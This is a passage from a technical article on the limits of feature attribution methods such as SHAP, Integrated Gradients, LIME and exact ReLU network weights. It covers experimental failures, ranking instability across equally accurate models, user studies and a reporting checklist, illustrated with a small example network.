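Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test cases per network. They varied each feature they examined by up to 10% of its range in either direction, then tested how well the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME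 did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than chance on images.

The poor result on direction comes partly from the rule used in the experiments, which took a larger contribution as a sign that the feature should go up. This rule can fail even for a linear model, because the sign of a contribution also depends on whether the feature is above or below its reference. The problem disappears when every feature's reference is its minimum, since no feature can then be below its reference. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did better with that reference than with the average. The experiments still show what happens when people read contributions as effects, which Bilodeau and colleagues say is common.

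Direct queries succeed because they measure the output at the inputs in question, while a complete attribution combines that output with the output at the reference. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01, and the output's slope is never steeper than 1. If such a change occurs, the slope limit means that the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. Each random query then has at least a 20% chance of finding a difference, and 11 queries have a more than 91% chance. If the output never changes, the queries won't falsely report a change.

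The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries. Queries also test only the model, so they don't account for other features that would change in the world at the same time.

Someone with a ReLU network's weights can check the effect of changing a single feature without sampling, by using ExactLine to find every linear piece the input crosses. In the example network with x1 fixed at 2, the output's slope in x2 is −1 below x2 = −1, 1 from there to x2 = 2, and 2 above that. Raising x2 therefore raises the output from any starting value of −1 or more, but at first lowers it from any starting value below −1.

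### Whether the theorem applies to exact weights

Exact local weights are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Inside the linear region, they give the correct answer to both questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature in a small enough window, a test that SHAP can fail. How small the window must be depends on the model, because a network can have a crease arbitrarily close to the input. Exact extraction also gives the distance to the nearest crease, which the gradient alone does not.

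Outside the region, exact weights have the same weakness as other attributions. Suppose we add a third unit to the example network, −5·ReLU(x2 − x1). This unit is off at (2, 1), so it doesn't change the output, the weights or the region there. But raising x2 from 1 to 3 increases the output from 5 to 8 in the original network and lowers it from 5 to 3 in the new one.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They take the models in a class that give the observed output at the input, then keep only those that would receive the same explanation. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit random labels. By this definition, a gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any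 slope at the input and bend immediately beyond it. SHAP values are informative about decision trees of limited depth, given enough labels, but not about trees of unlimited depth.

Günther and colleagues prove that, if a model's slopes are bounded, a gradient is informative when reported with a region where it changes only slowly. Their result is for differentiable functions, but the reason is simpler for a ReLU network, where the output at one point, the local linear weights and the region together determine every output in the region. This standard is low because a region of any size counts. Lee and colleagues' ordinary digit networks would meet it, although the region boundaries lie too close to most images for the explanation to be much use in planning a real change.

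### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Conclusions about the world face another problem, which comes from training. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it matches the order of the attributions in each model.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training could produce.
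- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the previous theorem.)

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first has the larger attribution and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. The proof needs no other assumption, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

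The theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption, so its importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree ensembles on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one was clearly more important. Across all pairs, 37% swapped in more than 10% of comparisons when each model had a different test set, and 23% did when the test set was fixed.

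These rankings average importance over many inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single inputs must be at least as unstable on average, but this doesn't follow. If one feature clearly dominates for half the inputs and another does for the rest, the ranking for each input can be stable even though the two features are nearly tied in the overall ranking.

Exact extraction faces the same problem. Suppose that x1 is always twice x2 in the data, as it is at (2, 1). These three networks then give the same output for every real case:

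| Network | Exact weights at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) | 3 and 1 |
| 2·ReLU(1.5·x1 − 1) + ReLU(0.5·x1) | 3.5 and 0 |
| 2·ReLU(3·x2 − 1) + ReLU(x2) | 0 and 7 |

No test on real data could show that one of the three networks is better than the others. Each row is exactly right about its own network, and the second network does ignore x2, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x2 doesn't matter in the world. The three outputs change by the same amount only when the change keeps x1 at twice x2. For example, when x2 rises by 1 and x1 by 2, all three outputs rise by 7.

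Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order remains uncertain. Averaging 25 models may not be enough for the closest pairs, since the two tumour measurements still swapped order in 30% of comparisons between such averages. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so presumably there was only one average and nothing to compare it with. An average also describes the training procedure, so it can't explain why the deployed model rejected an applicant.

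### Whether attributions help people judge models

Some evidence suggests that attributions can help people notice a bad model. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. This was an easy case because the flaw was visible in the pictures. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the predictions a second time without the explanations.

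Krishna and colleagues cite two less encouraging studies. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find errors, because the correct explanation of a model that has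 learned something strange will also look strange.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It is built around five choices that determine what an attribution means: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule (how a method divides credit as it works backwards through a network). The table lists these choices for two explanations of the example network at (2, 1), along with other details needed for the checks above.

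| | Exact weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | The network's only output, 5 | The same |
| Result | Effects of 3 and 1, intercept −2 | Contributions of 4.5 and 0.5, constant 0 |
| Value function | None | Absent features take their reference values |
| Reference | None | (0, 0) |
| Path | None | Average over both orders of adding the features |
| Perturbation distribution | None | All four combinations, with no sampling |
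| Conservation rule | None | None, as there is no backward pass |
| Where it applies | Within 0.707 in any direction, or for x2 from −1 to 2 if x1 stays at 2 | The comparison between (2, 1) and (0, 0) |
| Direct test | Raising x2 to 3 gives 8, while the weights predict 7 | Setting x2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, while its contribution is 0.5 |
| Conclusion supported | A small rise in either feature raises the output | x1 accounts for most of the difference from (0, 0) |
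| Conclusion not supported | x1 matters more than x2 in the world | Raising x1 by 1 would raise the output by 4.5 |
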